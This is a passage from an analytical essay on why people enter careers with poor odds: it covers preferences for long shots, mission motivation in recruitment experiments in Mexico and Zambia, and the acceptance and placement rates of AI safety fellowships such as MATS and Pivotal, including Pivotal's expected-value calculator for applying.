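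The draft also gives a modern version of Adam Smith's example. When the audience of the American television drama *Law & Order* rose by one standard deviation, the number of people taking the law-school entrance test later rose by 7.5 percent. By the time those students graduated, new lawyers' pay was 2.6 percent lower. A popular drama is unlikely to create jobs for lawyers, although something else could have changed at the same time.

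### A liking or a mistake?

These findings don't show whether people like long shots or misjudge the odds, as Grove and colleagues acknowledge. A teenager who watches Roger Federer win may know he has a one in ten thousand chance of matching him and enjoy having that chance, or he may wrongly think it is one in a hundred.

In the rule for entering, a liking for long shots raises the value a person places on a small chance of success, while a mistake about the odds changes how large she thinks that chance is. Accurate figures should therefore discourage someone who misjudged the odds, but not someone who likes long shots. Someone who knows the odds and finds the chance exciting is choosing well by her own standards, much like a person who buys a lottery ticket for fun, although she gives up far more for a scientific career.

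Even people who know the odds exactly typically give small chances too much weight, according to prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. In the two-stage example, a student who couldn't leave early would need just over a 10 percent chance of success to make starting worthwhile. If she knows her chance is 5 percent but treats it like 11 percent, she will start, and telling her the placement rate again wouldn't help.

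Choi and colleagues asked 394 American graduates about this. According to the *Online Appendix to Superstar Firms and College Major Choice*, most said their expectations had been wrong, while 29.6 percent had lottery-like preferences about income, meaning they liked long shots. These answers relied on memory, and the researchers left out anyone who had chosen a subject purely from interest, a group that would include many aspiring scientists.

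There is much stronger evidence that scientists misjudge the odds than that they like long shots. The chemistry students overestimated how many graduates become professors, but nobody has measured whether long shots appeal to them. A professor's salary is also modest compared with a tennis champion's winnings, so if a rare prize does attract people to science, it is more likely to be fame or a great discovery.

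### Bad news that comes late or changes nothing

The case for trying assumes that students get clear news early and act on it. In the two-stage example, suppose a student who gets bad news leaves with probability L and otherwise carries on to the end. Starting is then worth 92.25 + 9.75 × L, which is above 100 only if L is more than about 80 percent. A student who knows she finds it hard to give up therefore has less reason to start.

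Many scientists find it hard to quit. Sauermann and Roach asked students whether they agreed with the statement "When I fail in something, I am determined to continue trying until I succeed." Those who agreed were more likely to plan a postdoc. Persistence is useful in research, where most experiments fail, but it also makes people slower to quit, even though the option to quit could be what justified starting.

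Some students may continue without really deciding to. Only 62 percent of students in the biological and life sciences had thought about their careers to a large or great extent, and those who had thought more were less likely to plan a postdoc. Postdocs also knew much less about the alternatives than about academic research, which makes it hard to judge when to leave. Among postdocs in these fields, 4 percent reported a severe lack of information about careers in academic research, compared with 34 percent for research in established companies and 44 percent for careers outside research.

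PhD students can also find it hard to judge their own ability, because a failed project may reflect a lack of talent or a bad problem chosen by the supervisor. Chemistry students near the end of the PhD still gave themselves about a 20 percent chance of a faculty post, so on average they hadn't taken in much bad news. Students seem to find out sooner whether they want the career. In Roach and Sauermann's panel, a quarter of students lost interest in a faculty job within three years, most of them before finishing the PhD. Finding out whether one likes research is therefore probably a better reason to start a PhD than finding out whether one is good enough to become a professor.

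The argument weakens as training goes on. A scientist who finishes a first postdoc without a faculty offer knows her publication record and has probably seen how employers respond to it. Suppose, with the same values as before, that a second postdoc would cost her another 5 and lower her fallback from 95 to 90. She should take it only if it gives her at least about a 7 percent chance of a faculty post. A strong candidate may well have that chance, and others may take the postdoc for the visa or because they enjoy the work. But she can no longer justify worse odds by what she might learn, because the main thing she doesn't yet know is whether anyone will hire her.

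## What does a sense of mission do to career choices?

A scientist may accept poor odds because she wants a disease cured, whether or not she enjoys laboratory work. This mission motivation differs from a taste for science because the goal matters more to her than the freedom to choose her own problems. Most of the best evidence on mission motivation comes from outside science. Economists have run recruitment experiments with health workers, government staff and office workers, and psychologists have studied musicians and zookeepers who feel called to their work.

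### Workers who share the goal

The economists Besley and Ghatak set out the standard model in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). An employer hires one worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker's effort, e, is the probability of success, and it costs her e²/2. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a basic wage and adds a bonus, B, if the project succeeds. Some workers also care about the project itself, and for them success is worth an extra M. A worker chooses the effort that maximises

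e × (B + M) − e²/2,

which is e = B + M. For the same bonus, someone who cares about the goal works harder.

If success is worth V to the employer, it will choose the bonus that maximises (V − B) × (B + M). That bonus is

B = (V − M) / 2,

or zero if the worker cares about success at least as much as the employer does. Suppose V is 0.6. A worker who cares only about money gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30 percent of the time. A worker with an M of 0.2 gets a bonus of only 0.2 but succeeds 40 percent of the time. Her average bonus is slightly lower (0.08 instead of 0.09), but she is better off because she values the success, and the employer's average gain before the basic wage rises from 0.09 to 0.16.

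The result is harsher if both workers have good offers elsewhere. The employer then makes the job just attractive enough to keep each of them, so it can pay the committed worker a bonus exactly M lower. She ends up no better off than in her other job, and the employer keeps the whole benefit of her commitment.

People also disagree about goals. Two teachers may both care about education but want different curriculums. In Besley and Ghatak's model, workers and employers sort themselves by mission, because a pair who share a goal can always produce more value than a pair who don't. As evidence, they cite studies in which for-profit hospitals relied more on performance bonuses for managers than nonprofit hospitals did. But good performance may also be harder to measure at nonprofit hospitals, so the model is only one possible explanation.

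Besley and Ghatak's model predicts that a charity offering low pay will attract mainly people who share its aims. It doesn't show whether better pay would drive those people out or just reduce their share by attracting others who want the money. The model assumes that all workers are equally able and that employers can see who is committed. Real employers have to guess who is committed, and they also want ability.

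### Higher pay in Mexico

In 2011 the Mexican government set out to hire 350 community development agents for some of its poorest and most violent municipalities. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) reports an experiment built into the recruitment. In 65 randomly chosen localities, recruiters offered 5,000 pesos a month, and in another 41 they offered 3,750. The 2,254 applicants sat a three-hour exam that included an intelligence test and a 40-statement questionnaire about their motivation for public service.

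The higher wage attracted more capable applicants. They had earned about 22 percent more in their previous jobs and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the intelligence test. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on public service motivation, according to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*. That difference is small, and more capable applicants may be better at guessing which answers a government recruiter wants. However, Dal Bó and colleagues found no sign that applicants manipulated their answers. The safest conclusion is that higher pay did not drive out motivated applicants.

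In their model, a person wants the job if the wage plus the value she places on public service exceeds what she could earn elsewhere. If this motivation is unrelated to earning power, a higher wage brings in people who care less. But suppose three people could earn 80, 100 and 120 elsewhere and value public service at 5, 10 and 15. At a wage of 80, only the least motivated applies. At 110, all three apply, and average motivation doubles from 5 to 10. Higher pay can therefore raise average motivation if the people who care most could also earn the most elsewhere.

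### Career prospects in Zambia

A year earlier, Zambia's government had begun recruiting two community health assistants for each of 167 rural communities. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, randomly divided the country's 48 participating districts into two groups. In one group, recruitment posters used the line "Want to serve your community?" and listed the benefits to family and neighbours. In the other, they used the phrase "boost your career" and listed higher positions that recruits might reach, such as nurse or clinical officer. All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned the same facts about promotion, so later differences in their work should reflect who had applied rather than what the posters had promised them.

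The researchers measured prosociality, or concern for others, by asking applicants whether they saw themselves in the community in five to ten years and how much they felt their interests overlapped with the community's.

| Group and measure | Career poster | Community poster |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants: average exam score | 24.8 | 23.3 |
| Applicants: prosociality | 2.34 | 2.51 |
| Applicants: aim for a higher-ranked post | 25% | 19% |
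| Chosen candidates: average exam score | 27.2 | 25.6 |
| Chosen candidates: prosociality | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| Chosen candidates: aim for a higher-ranked post | 36% | 25% |

The career poster attracted better-qualified applicants who seemed to care somewhat less about the community. But the gap in prosociality could easily be chance, since one that large would appear at least one time in five if the posters made no difference. In an earlier version of the study, Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee (2014) wrote that career incentives had not displaced prosocial preferences, while the 2020 abstract states that these incentives attract less prosocial applicants. The data don't firmly support either statement. The measure may also understate how much ambitious people care about their community, since someone who hopes to become a nurse may expect to move away, however much she cares about her neighbours.

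The gap disappeared among the candidates chosen, because the selection panels gave most weight to exam results and the best-qualified applicants were equally prosocial in both groups. Ashraf and colleagues explain this similarity with a rule much like the one for entering. A person applies if her chance of getting the job times its value to her, minus the cost of applying, exceeds the value of her alternative. Very able people have good alternatives, so those who apply to be village health workers must care a lot about the work.

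The same rule shows why committed people apply at worse odds. If the alternative is worth 40 and applying costs 2, someone who values the job at 60 needs a 70 percent chance, while someone who values it at 120 needs only 35 percent. (The rule gives a failed applicant nothing to fall back on, so it exaggerates the chance that both of them need.)

Over their first 18 months, health workers recruited with the career poster made 29 percent more household visits than the others, or 94 more than the others' average of 319. In the communities they served, the share of young children who were underweight was 25 percent lower. But few of them went on to the careers in the advertisement. By 2019, only 5 of the 307 health workers from both groups had applied for higher professional training.

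### Why the experiments disagree

Other evidence suggests that money can put motivated people off. In a 2019 study by Deserranno, cited by Ashraf and colleagues, expecting higher earnings discouraged prosocial people from applying for a charity job that combined health promotion with selling. Higher pay had no such effect in Mexico, and in Zambia any such effect was limited to applicants whom the panels were unlikely to choose.

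The jobs may explain some of the difference. Applicants who hear that a charity worker can earn a lot may conclude that the job is mostly selling, but they learn little about a community agent's work from a higher government salary. How employers choose among applicants also matters. Employers who pick the ablest applicants can offer good prospects and still hire committed people. If the Zambian panels had drawn names at random, their recruits' prosociality would typically have been 2.46 with the career poster and 2.54 with the community one.

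Advertising a mission can also attract good applicants. In a field experiment by the economists Hedblom, Hickman and List, a company recruited people to analyze pictures from Google Street View. The public radio station WFAE (2019) reported that applications rose by 25 percent when the company advertised its work for disadvantaged children. The economists calculated that getting the same increase through pay would have meant raising it from $11 an hour to almost $15. Once hired, people who had seen the message also made fewer mistakes and analyzed more pictures.

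The rise in applications fits Besley and Ghatak's prediction that people will do more for an employer whose goal they share. But applicants may also expect a company that helps children to treat its staff well, which would attract even people who don't care about the mission. Applying for an hourly job also takes little effort, so the result can't show how many years of low pay someone would accept for a cause.

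If the number of jobs stays the same, a 25 percent increase in applicants lowers their average chance of getting one by a fifth. A popular mission can therefore create poor odds as well as make people willing to accept them.

### Callings and confidence

These experiments measured what people want, but a strong attachment to a career could also change what they believe about their chances. In *Follow your heart or your head*, the psychologists Dobrow and Heller (2015) studied this in young musicians. They define a calling as "a consuming, meaningful passion" for a field. This is not quite the same as mission motivation, because a musician can feel called to the violin without wanting to help anyone or serve a larger goal.

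The study surveyed 450 amateur musicians five times over 11 years, from high school into adulthood, according to its conference version, *Siren song* (2014). Those with a stronger early calling tended to rate their own ability higher, regardless of their actual ability. Musicians who rated themselves higher were then more likely to pursue music professionally. Awards won in competitions, the researchers' measure of actual ability, did not account for who pursued music professionally.

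Competition awards are a crude measure of talent, so some of the extra confidence may be justified. A student who practises hard and hears praise from her teacher may know something about her playing that her awards don't reflect. The researchers also couldn't assign callings at random. In *The development of calling*, an earlier study of 567 young musicians, Dobrow (2007) found that continued involvement in music and encouragement from other people shaped how strong a calling became. Encouragement could strengthen a student's calling and raise her opinion of her ability at the same time, without one causing the other.

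Ability did not significantly predict the strength of a calling in that earlier study. If the same is true of research, a student's passion for it is not evidence that she will be good at it.

People who overrate their ability overestimate how they compare with their peers, not how good the job market is. A strong calling might therefore help explain the life-science postdocs' overconfidence, but not the chemistry students' main error, which was optimism about the job market.

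A calling may also make such errors harder to correct. Dobrow and Tosti-Kharas (2012) found that people with a stronger calling were more willing to ignore advice that discouraged them from pursuing it. That isn't always unreasonable. A teacher who advises a student against a musical career is judging both the student's chances and whether success would be worth the risk. The student can reasonably disagree about the risk, since she may value the career far more than her teacher supposes, but she has less reason to dismiss the estimate of her chances, because the teacher has probably seen many more students try.

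### What zookeepers give up

Bunderson and Thompson (2009) interviewed and then surveyed zookeepers, whose work is often dirty and poorly paid. Those who felt a calling found more meaning in their work and identified more strongly with it. They were also more likely to see the work as a moral duty and to sacrifice pay, free time and comfort for it.

A sense of duty makes workers easier to exploit, because a manager who knows the keepers won't abandon the animals has less need to pay them well. In Besley and Ghatak's model, the committed worker accepts a smaller bonus because she gets something else she values, and she can leave if the terms get worse. A zookeeper who believes leaving would be wrong is in a weaker position. But the keepers with a calling also held their zoos to higher standards, so a manager who neglected the animals to save money could lose their goodwill.

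The survey can't show how much of the sacrifice the keepers expected when they chose the job. Some may have knowingly accepted low pay, while others may have come to see the work as a duty only after years of doing it.

### Three effects on the decision to enter

A mission can make success more valuable, make the attempt itself more worthwhile, and distort a person's estimate of her chances. The earlier example shows how these effects combine. The alternative career was worth 100, the fallback 95 and the faculty post 195. Trying for the post reduced the value of either outcome by 10, so the break-even chance of getting it was 15 percent.

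Suppose the student wants to cure a disease, and doing so as a professor would be worth an extra 50 to her. The break-even chance falls to 10 percent. If working on the disease during her training is also worth 6 to her, the cost of trying drops to 4 and the break-even chance to 6 percent. Her real chance is 5 percent, so she should still stay out, though only just. But if her sense of mission also leads her to believe her chance is 8 percent, she will enter.

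Only the last of these effects is a mistake, and a small further change could make entering the right choice for her. Suppose she could still work on the disease at a company if she missed a faculty post. If this raised the value of her fallback from 95 to 99, the break-even chance would be about 3.4 percent.

The three effects are hard to tell apart from people's choices, because each leads people to enter at worse odds. The recruitment experiments show that a mission can make a job more attractive, but they didn't measure what applicants believed about their chances. Dobrow and Heller measured students' beliefs about their ability, but not how much each student valued a musical career. To separate the effects, a study would have to ask the same people how likely they think they are to succeed and how much they value the career, then compare their forecasts with what happened.

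### Whether someone else would do the job as well

Besley and Ghatak note that some people want to be personally involved in achieving a goal they care about, a motive economists call "warm glow". They give this as one reason why donating to a charity may not satisfy someone who would like to work there. A person who wants to help cure a disease herself gets what she wants by doing the work, even if someone else would have done it equally well. If she mainly wants the disease cured, she should count only what her work adds to what would have happened without her.

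The Zambian figures show how large the correction for replacement can be. A health worker recruited with the career poster made about 413 visits in 18 months, and one recruited with the community poster made about 319. If someone who would make 413 visits turned the job down and someone who would make 319 took it, the community would lose 94 visits, less than a quarter of the first person's total. A replacement was often available, since the panels could name up to three reserves for each health post.

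In the example of the student who wants to cure a disease, the mission made success worth an extra 50. If the next candidate for the faculty post would achieve 80 percent as much, only 10 of that 50 depends on her getting the post. Leaving out her enjoyment of training, her break-even chance is then nearly 14 percent instead of 10. This correction is more likely to be large when the odds are poor, because a post with many strong applicants probably has a good runner-up. It could still be small, since the best researcher in a field may be far better than the next.

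Some jobs are hard to fill, and a capable person who takes one may do work that would mostly go undone otherwise. In Mexico, only 43 percent of the people first offered a job at the lower wage accepted it, and J-PAL reports that acceptance was much lower in places with poor living conditions.

What the two candidates would do otherwise matters as well. If she takes the job instead of him, the gain to the goal is

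(her work in the job − his work in the job) + (his work elsewhere − her work elsewhere).

Suppose she would contribute 100 in the job and he would contribute 80, but elsewhere she would contribute 60 and he would contribute 30. If she takes the job instead of him, the contribution there is 20 higher, but the contribution elsewhere is 30 lower, for a net loss of 10. The employer should prefer her, but she would do more for the goal by leaving the job to him.

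## What are the odds of entering AI safety research, and what are newcomers told?

AI safety research also attracts far more people than it has room for, but it turns most of them away early. A chemist may spend eight years or more on a PhD and a postdoc before she knows whether she will get a faculty post. Someone rejected from an AI safety fellowship, a paid, mentored research programme lasting a few months, has usually spent only hours or days on the application.

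### From first course to first job

Newcomers commonly take a part-time introductory course, do a fellowship, and then look for a junior job at an AI company, a non-profit or a government institute. Some first do an unpaid research project through a part-time programme such as SPAR, which is online and took about 300 people in one round in 2025.

Data on each step into AI safety research are incomplete. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, has trained more than 7,000 people since 2022, according to Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site. That is probably fewer than 2,000 a year, while an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. Many fellows must therefore have skipped BlueDot's courses, unless the fellowship estimate is too high. Nobody seems to know how many junior jobs there are for them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026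 review of published writing on hiring, found no good estimate since 2023 of how many people work in the field.

The best figures come from MATS, a large fellowship based in Berkeley and London. Its fellows spend 12 weeks on research with mentors from AI companies and research groups. For the round that starts in January 2027, MATS offers a $19,200 stipend plus free housing and food. In summer 2022, its first round with open applications, it accepted 33 percent of applicants. In summer 2025, it accepted 4.3 percent of those who submitted the first form, or about 7 percent of those who completed every stage.

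The two acceptance rates for 2025, about 4 percent and 7 percent, describe the same fellows. MATS's *Summer 2025* gives a cohort of 98, so at the lower rate about 2,300 people must have submitted the first form. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 1,454 completed applications, which gives the higher rate. If most of the others gave up, 7 percent is the better guide for someone who intends to finish the application.

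### The summer 2026 round

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows the summer 2026 applicants from the first form to the final offers.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor group | 189 | 8.6% |
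| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% |

These counts come from MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses of MATS's selection data dated 10 May. The set is hosted at a different address from MATS's own website, and its notes on software bugs and "project memory" suggest that an AI agent wrote it. Some of the commentary contradicts the tables. For example, the commentary gives applicants in computing infrastructure higher pass rates at most stages than those in experimental research, but in the tables their rates are lower at every stage. The counts themselves look sound because they fit MATS's official figures. MATS tells applicants that it selects about 4 to 7 percent of them, and MATS's *Summer 2026* gives a cohort of 120 fellows.

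The largest cut came before mentors chose among the applicants. A language model screened the first forms, and automated scoring then removed 1,187 of the 1,991 people who passed that screen. Of the 804 who reached the mentors, 15.7 percent got an offer.

An applicant who narrowly misses a place learns little about how good a researcher she would be. MATS found that the information in fellows' applications explained only 8 to 34 percent of the variation in their mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them. Part of the reason must be that mentors rated only the people who got in, who were already strong on paper. The same information might separate strong applicants from weak ones quite well.

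Other fellowships are about as hard to enter. Pivotal, a nine-week programme in London, typically accepts around 3 percent of applicants. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026), 14 people won places from 240 applications, or about 6 percent.

### Applying again and applying elsewhere

About 26 percent of summer 2026 applicants to MATS had applied before. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 15.2 percent of returning applicants received a ranking from at least one mentor group, compared with 6.2 percent of first-time applicants. Returning applicants may have become better researchers or learned how to write the application. People who came close the first time may also be more likely to apply again.

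The gap was smaller among applicants who had reached the mentors, at 25.9 percent against 14.6 percent. The analysis concludes that mentors didn't see the two groups very differently, but a rate nearly 1.8 times as high is still a large difference. (The exact rates are uncertain, because this comparison includes 791 people in experimental research at that stage and the table of stages has only 638.)

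MATS encourages people to reapply and says that it routinely accepts candidates who have applied many times. How much reapplying helps depends on how unequal applicants' chances are. If every application had an independent 5.7 percent chance, someone who applied three times would have a 16 percent chance of at least one offer. If instead one applicant in ten had a 50 percent chance each time and the rest had 0.8 percent, the overall acceptance rate would still be 5.7 percent. After three attempts, a strong applicant would then have an 88 percent chance of at least one offer, and each of the others would have about 2 percent.

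People apply to several programmes, so the acceptance rate of each one understates their chance of getting into at least one. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same five fellowships, and each fellowship takes 50 of them, or 5 percent. If nobody takes more than one place, 250 people, a quarter of the applicants, become fellows.

*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), a log by an applicant who writes as yeedrag, describes about 61 hours of work on applications to seven programmes. The MATS application took 22 hours, including a coding test that also counted for another fellowship, and was rejected. The ERA application took three and a half hours and led to an offer, though the applicant believed that ERA accepted about 1 percent of applicants. SPAR and Astra, a paid fellowship in Berkeley, also made offers. The log can't show how common such results are,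 since applicants with several offers have more reason to publish one.

Most of the work of becoming a strong applicant comes before applying. MATS advises people to do research projects, attend technical boot camps, publish what they find and perhaps take a master's degree or PhD in AI safety. In the round before summer 2026, MATS reports that 36 percent of applicants had a master's as their highest degree and 28 percent were at doctoral level. Few of them would have gone to graduate school only to get a fellowship, but for anyone who did, those years are part of the time spent pursuing it.

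### What happens to the fellows

Most MATS fellows stay in the field. In May 2026, MATS reported that 80 percent of alumni who had finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. By August, it was reporting 75 percent for those who had finished before 2026. The later figure adds the 2025 fellows, so either they have a lower rate or some earlier fellows have left. If a third of the larger group finished in 2025 and the rate for earlier fellows is still 80 percent, only 65 percent of the 2025 fellows work in the field. The 2025 fellows have had less time to find a job.

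Neither percentage includes applicants whom MATS rejected, some of whom will have entered the field another way. The figures also don't show what fellows would have done without MATS, and someone good enough to win a place might have found a safety job anyway.

Figures based on voluntary responses from alumni are probably too high. In 2025, 123 people answered a voluntary MATS survey. A MATS table covering 106 of them shows about 95 percent working at an AI safety organisation, but the accompanying text puts the share at 50 to 80 percent or more. Engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, according to the analysis.

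LinkedIn profiles have a similar bias. In a dataset of 647 people who listed one of nine fellowships on LinkedIn, about 80 percent were classified as working in AI safety, based on quick judgements made with some help from AI tools. The dataset probably includes only a third to a half of all alumni, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention a fellowship. If half of the missing alumni work in AI safety, the share among all alumni is 60 to 65 percent.

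The same profiles show that a fellowship doesn't always lead straight to a job. About 11 percent of fellows later did another fellowship, and 12 percent had done one before. At ERA, 20 percent went on to another, compared with 7 percent at MATS. Some may have needed more training, while others may have needed the income or had no job offer.

MATS also funds about 75 percent of its fellows for an extension of 6 to 12 months, according to *Applying to MATS*. Fellows on an extension are doing safety research but may not yet have found an employer, so a placement rate measured soon after the first 12 weeks could be misleading.

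Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a four-month fellowship and hires many of its fellows. According to an older description, preserved in an unofficial copy as *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, over 40 percent of the first cohort had joined the company full-time. By autumn 2026, more than 200 people had taken part, and Anthropic said that over 35 percent of past fellows had joined. Some published figures count offers instead, and these will be higher if anyone declines. An Anthropic job advertisement said that over 40 percent of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer, and Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* gives a range of 25 to 50 percent. All these figures leave out fellows who took safety jobs elsewhere, so they understate how many stayed in the field.

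Other programmes mostly give examples of where their alumni went. Pivotal says that its 129 alumni include people who went on to the UK AI Security Institute, DeepMind and PhD programmes at Oxford and Stanford, but it doesn't say how many did. An applicant who judges her odds by such a list may fail to account for how the examples were selected, a mistake called selection neglect.

### Why the match with chemistry misleads

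If MATS accepts 5.7 percent of applicants and 75 percent of fellows later work in the field, about 4.3 percent of applicants both get in and go on to work in the field. Using the older figure of 80 percent gives 4.6 percent. Both results are close to the 5 percent of chemistry PhDs who get a research-university post, but that figure covers a different group and a different outcome.

| Group | Outcome | Rate |
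|---|---|---|
| MATS applicants, summer 2026 | Offer, then work in AI safety | about 4% |
| MATS fellows who finished before 2026 | Work in AI safety | 75% |
| Chemistry PhD graduates | Research-university faculty post | about 5% |
| Chemists who take a postdoc | Research-university faculty post | about 15% |
| Former biomedical postdocs, ten years after the PhD | Doing some research | 72% |

The chemistry rate covers only people who got into graduate school and finished. The comparable rate for AI safety starts with people who got into MATS, 75 percent of whom later work in AI safety. A chemistry rate that started with everyone who applied to graduate school would be lower than 5 percent.

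The outcomes also differ. A tenure-track job at a research university is one of the best jobs in chemistry, while "working in AI safety" can include a first job at a small non-profit. The 72 percent of former biomedical postdocs who still do some research is a fairer comparison with the 75 percent of MATS fellows. Leading a research group would be closer to a professorship, but nobody has published the share of fellows who go on to do that.

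The losses from failing differ even more. A MATS applicant rejected by every mentor loses perhaps 22 hours, while a chemist who misses a faculty post after a long postdoc has given up years of higher pay. In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, a former fellow from South Africa describes applying to every open fellowship and getting several rejections before MATS made an offer. The fellow didn't give notice at work until the Monday after the offer, whereas an aspiring professor has to start a PhD long before any faculty offer.

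The early filter doesn't remove all the risk. The fellow still gave up a job and a home for a few months of funding, and roughly a quarter of MATS alumni no longer work in the field. But someone deciding whether to accept a fellowship has a much higher chance of success than a new PhD student, and loses less time if it goes badly.

### A shortage of supervisors

Fellowships often tell newcomers that the field needs more people. In its August 2026 call for applications, MATS describes reducing risks from powerful AI as one of the world's most "urgent and talent-constrained challenges". A reader could take that to mean a capable beginner will easily find a job.

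In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described many talented juniors but too few senior researchers to supervise them. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors well, so organisations mainly hire people who need little supervision, even when they have money for more staff.

An organisation can be short of talent while rejecting nearly everyone who applies. Suppose it has five senior researchers who can each supervise two juniors. If 200 capable people apply for those ten junior places, it must reject 190. Hiring another senior researcher would let it take two more juniors, while an extra junior applicant would only raise the number of rejections to 191.

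A shortage of willing mentors may not be the only obstacle for newcomers. For the summer 2025 round of MATS, 115 people applied to be mentors, and 57 mentors took part. The programme may have lacked money or space for the others, or judged that they would not supervise well enough.

Supervising a poor hire takes up a senior researcher's time, so employers rely heavily on references from trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate. A fellowship gives newcomers a chance to earn such a reference. MATS reports that in the alumni survey, 32 people said the program had helped by improving their research or technical skills, 30 by strengthening their CV, 24 by providing professional connections and 21 by providing a mentor's reference.

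The interviews give impressions rather than counts of vacancies, and MATS chose whom to interview. MATS also trains people for these jobs, so it has an interest in how employers see its trainees. But because MATS recruits juniors, it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how many there already are, which makes that finding more credible.

The employers expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years. They said experienced engineers get more out of AI tools because they notice badly designed code, which juniors often accept. They expected to need more people who can choose good research questions and direct AI systems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) reported that AI agents had reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, and that the agents' best methods beat ideas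 from 28 experienced researchers.

A fellow who starts at MATS in January 2027 and takes a 12-month extension will be looking for a job in spring 2028, when the predicted fall in demand may have begun. The 75 percent placement rate comes from people who finished by the end of 2025, so it may overstate her chances. But the employers could be wrong about the timing. Teichman said MATS had not formally checked whether its similar 2024 report had proved accurate, although he thought its broad picture was still right.

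### Pivotal's calculator

Pivotal worries that low acceptance rates put off good applicants. In *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?*, it offers a formula for the expected value of applying:

EV = P × (V<sub>F</sub> + V<sub>I</sub> − V<sub>C</sub>) + V<sub>N</sub> − C.

P is the applicant's chance of getting in. V<sub>F</sub> is the financial value of the fellowship, and V<sub>I</sub> is everything else she gains from it, such as mentoring, contacts and progress on a problem she cares about. V<sub>C</sub> is what she would earn or gain if she spent the weeks of the fellowship on something else. V<sub>N</sub> is the value of what she learns by applying, which Pivotal sets at £10, and C is the value of the time the application takes.

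Pivotal's first example is an undergraduate who thinks she has a 2 percent chance. The fellowship is worth £7,500 to her in money and £8,000 in other ways, and she would otherwise earn £3,000 from part-time work. She values her time at £20 an hour and spends four hours on the form. Applying is worth

0.02 × (7,500 + 8,000 − 3,000) + 10 − 80 = £180.

She should apply if her chance is above 0.56 percent. Even if she values only the money, applying is still worth £20 to her. The break-even chance is so low because a rejection leaves her where she was, with only a few hours lost. In the rule for entering, the fallback F therefore equals the alternative A, so the break-even chance is the cost of trying divided by the gain from success.

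Applying may not be worthwhile for someone with a good job. Pivotal's second example is a professional who has a 10 percent chance of getting in and would give up £16,000 in pay to take part. She values the other benefits at £10,000 and her time at £60 an hour. On average, applying for the ordinary fellowship loses her £20 if the form takes three hours and gains her £40 if it takes two.

The most important of several objections raised by a discouraged applicant in the comments was that chances are probably very unequal, with a few exceptional candidates likely to get in and most people having almost no chance. If 6 percent of applicants had a 50 percent chance and the rest had 0.5 percent, the overall rate would be about 3.5 percent. An undergraduate in the larger group would then lose about £7.50 by applying, even though the average rate would make it look well worth her time. Pivotal already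 advises people not to treat the average as their own chance, but admits it can't tell them what their chance is.

The commenter also pointed out that a full-time job hunter who applies gives up time for another application rather than an evening off. Pivotal replied that she can account for this by valuing her time more highly, and that what she would do during the fellowship matters far more because it lasts over a hundred times as long as the application. That is right for someone likely to get in, but the value of those weeks counts only if she is accepted, and she spends the hours applying either way. With a 0.5 percent chance of acceptance, the value she places on her time can easily determine whether applying is worthwhile.

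Rejections are also demoralising, and the commenter expected to learn more from applying to programmes with better odds, because interviews are informative and most rejections come without feedback. Pivotal suggested that people who hate applying should put an even higher value on their time, and thought the difference in information was usually too small to matter. It agreed that anyone who counts the contacts and satisfaction they would gain from the fellowship should also count what they would gain from their current job.

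Pivotal guessed that fellowship acceptance rates across the field had been roughly constant for about two years, because programmes had grown along with interest. Its own fellowship grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. MATS's figures since summer 2025 are consistent with a constant rate, although its acceptance rate fell steeply before then.

Pivotal has an interest in attracting applicants, and its closing advice favors applying. It tells readers to "listen to your gut and apply" if a calculator result against applying feels wrong, but to trust the numbers if the result favors applying and they feel unsure. Pivotal does say that someone with a 1 percent chance, valuable time, a strong alternative and doubts about the career probably shouldn't apply.

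The calculator also led Pivotal to shorten its application form. For its summer 2026 round, Pivotal said the main part should take most people under an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. If the undergraduate needs two hours instead of four, her break-even chance falls from 0.56 to 0.24 percent. The shorter form saves every applicant time, but it also makes applying worthwhile for people with even less chance of success. If enough of them apply, the acceptance rate will fall further, even though it will be no harder for a strong candidate to get a place.

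## Do the same forces draw newcomers into AI safety research?

Applying for an AI safety fellowship takes hours or days, while a PhD takes years, so a large number of applicants is much weaker evidence of overconfidence than a large number of PhD students. A survey asking newcomers how likely they think they are to get a job in the field would be better evidence, but nobody appears to have published one. Researchers and training programmes have recorded more about newcomers' motives, though mostly from small groups of people who were already committed.

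### What newcomers believe about their chances

MATS made offers to 5.7 percent of its summer 2026 applicants. Applying can be sensible at those odds, partly because most applicants drop out before the stages that take the most time. For an earlier round, yeedrag spent 4 hours on the general form, 2 on a coding test, 13 on applications to particular mentors and 3 on a work test. Suppose that everyone does the form and the coding test, that only people who reach the mentors write the mentor applications, and that only those invited to a work test or interview spend the last 3 hours. At the summer 2026 rates, the average applicant would spend

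6 + 0.365 × 13 + 0.236 × 3 ≈ 11.5 hours.

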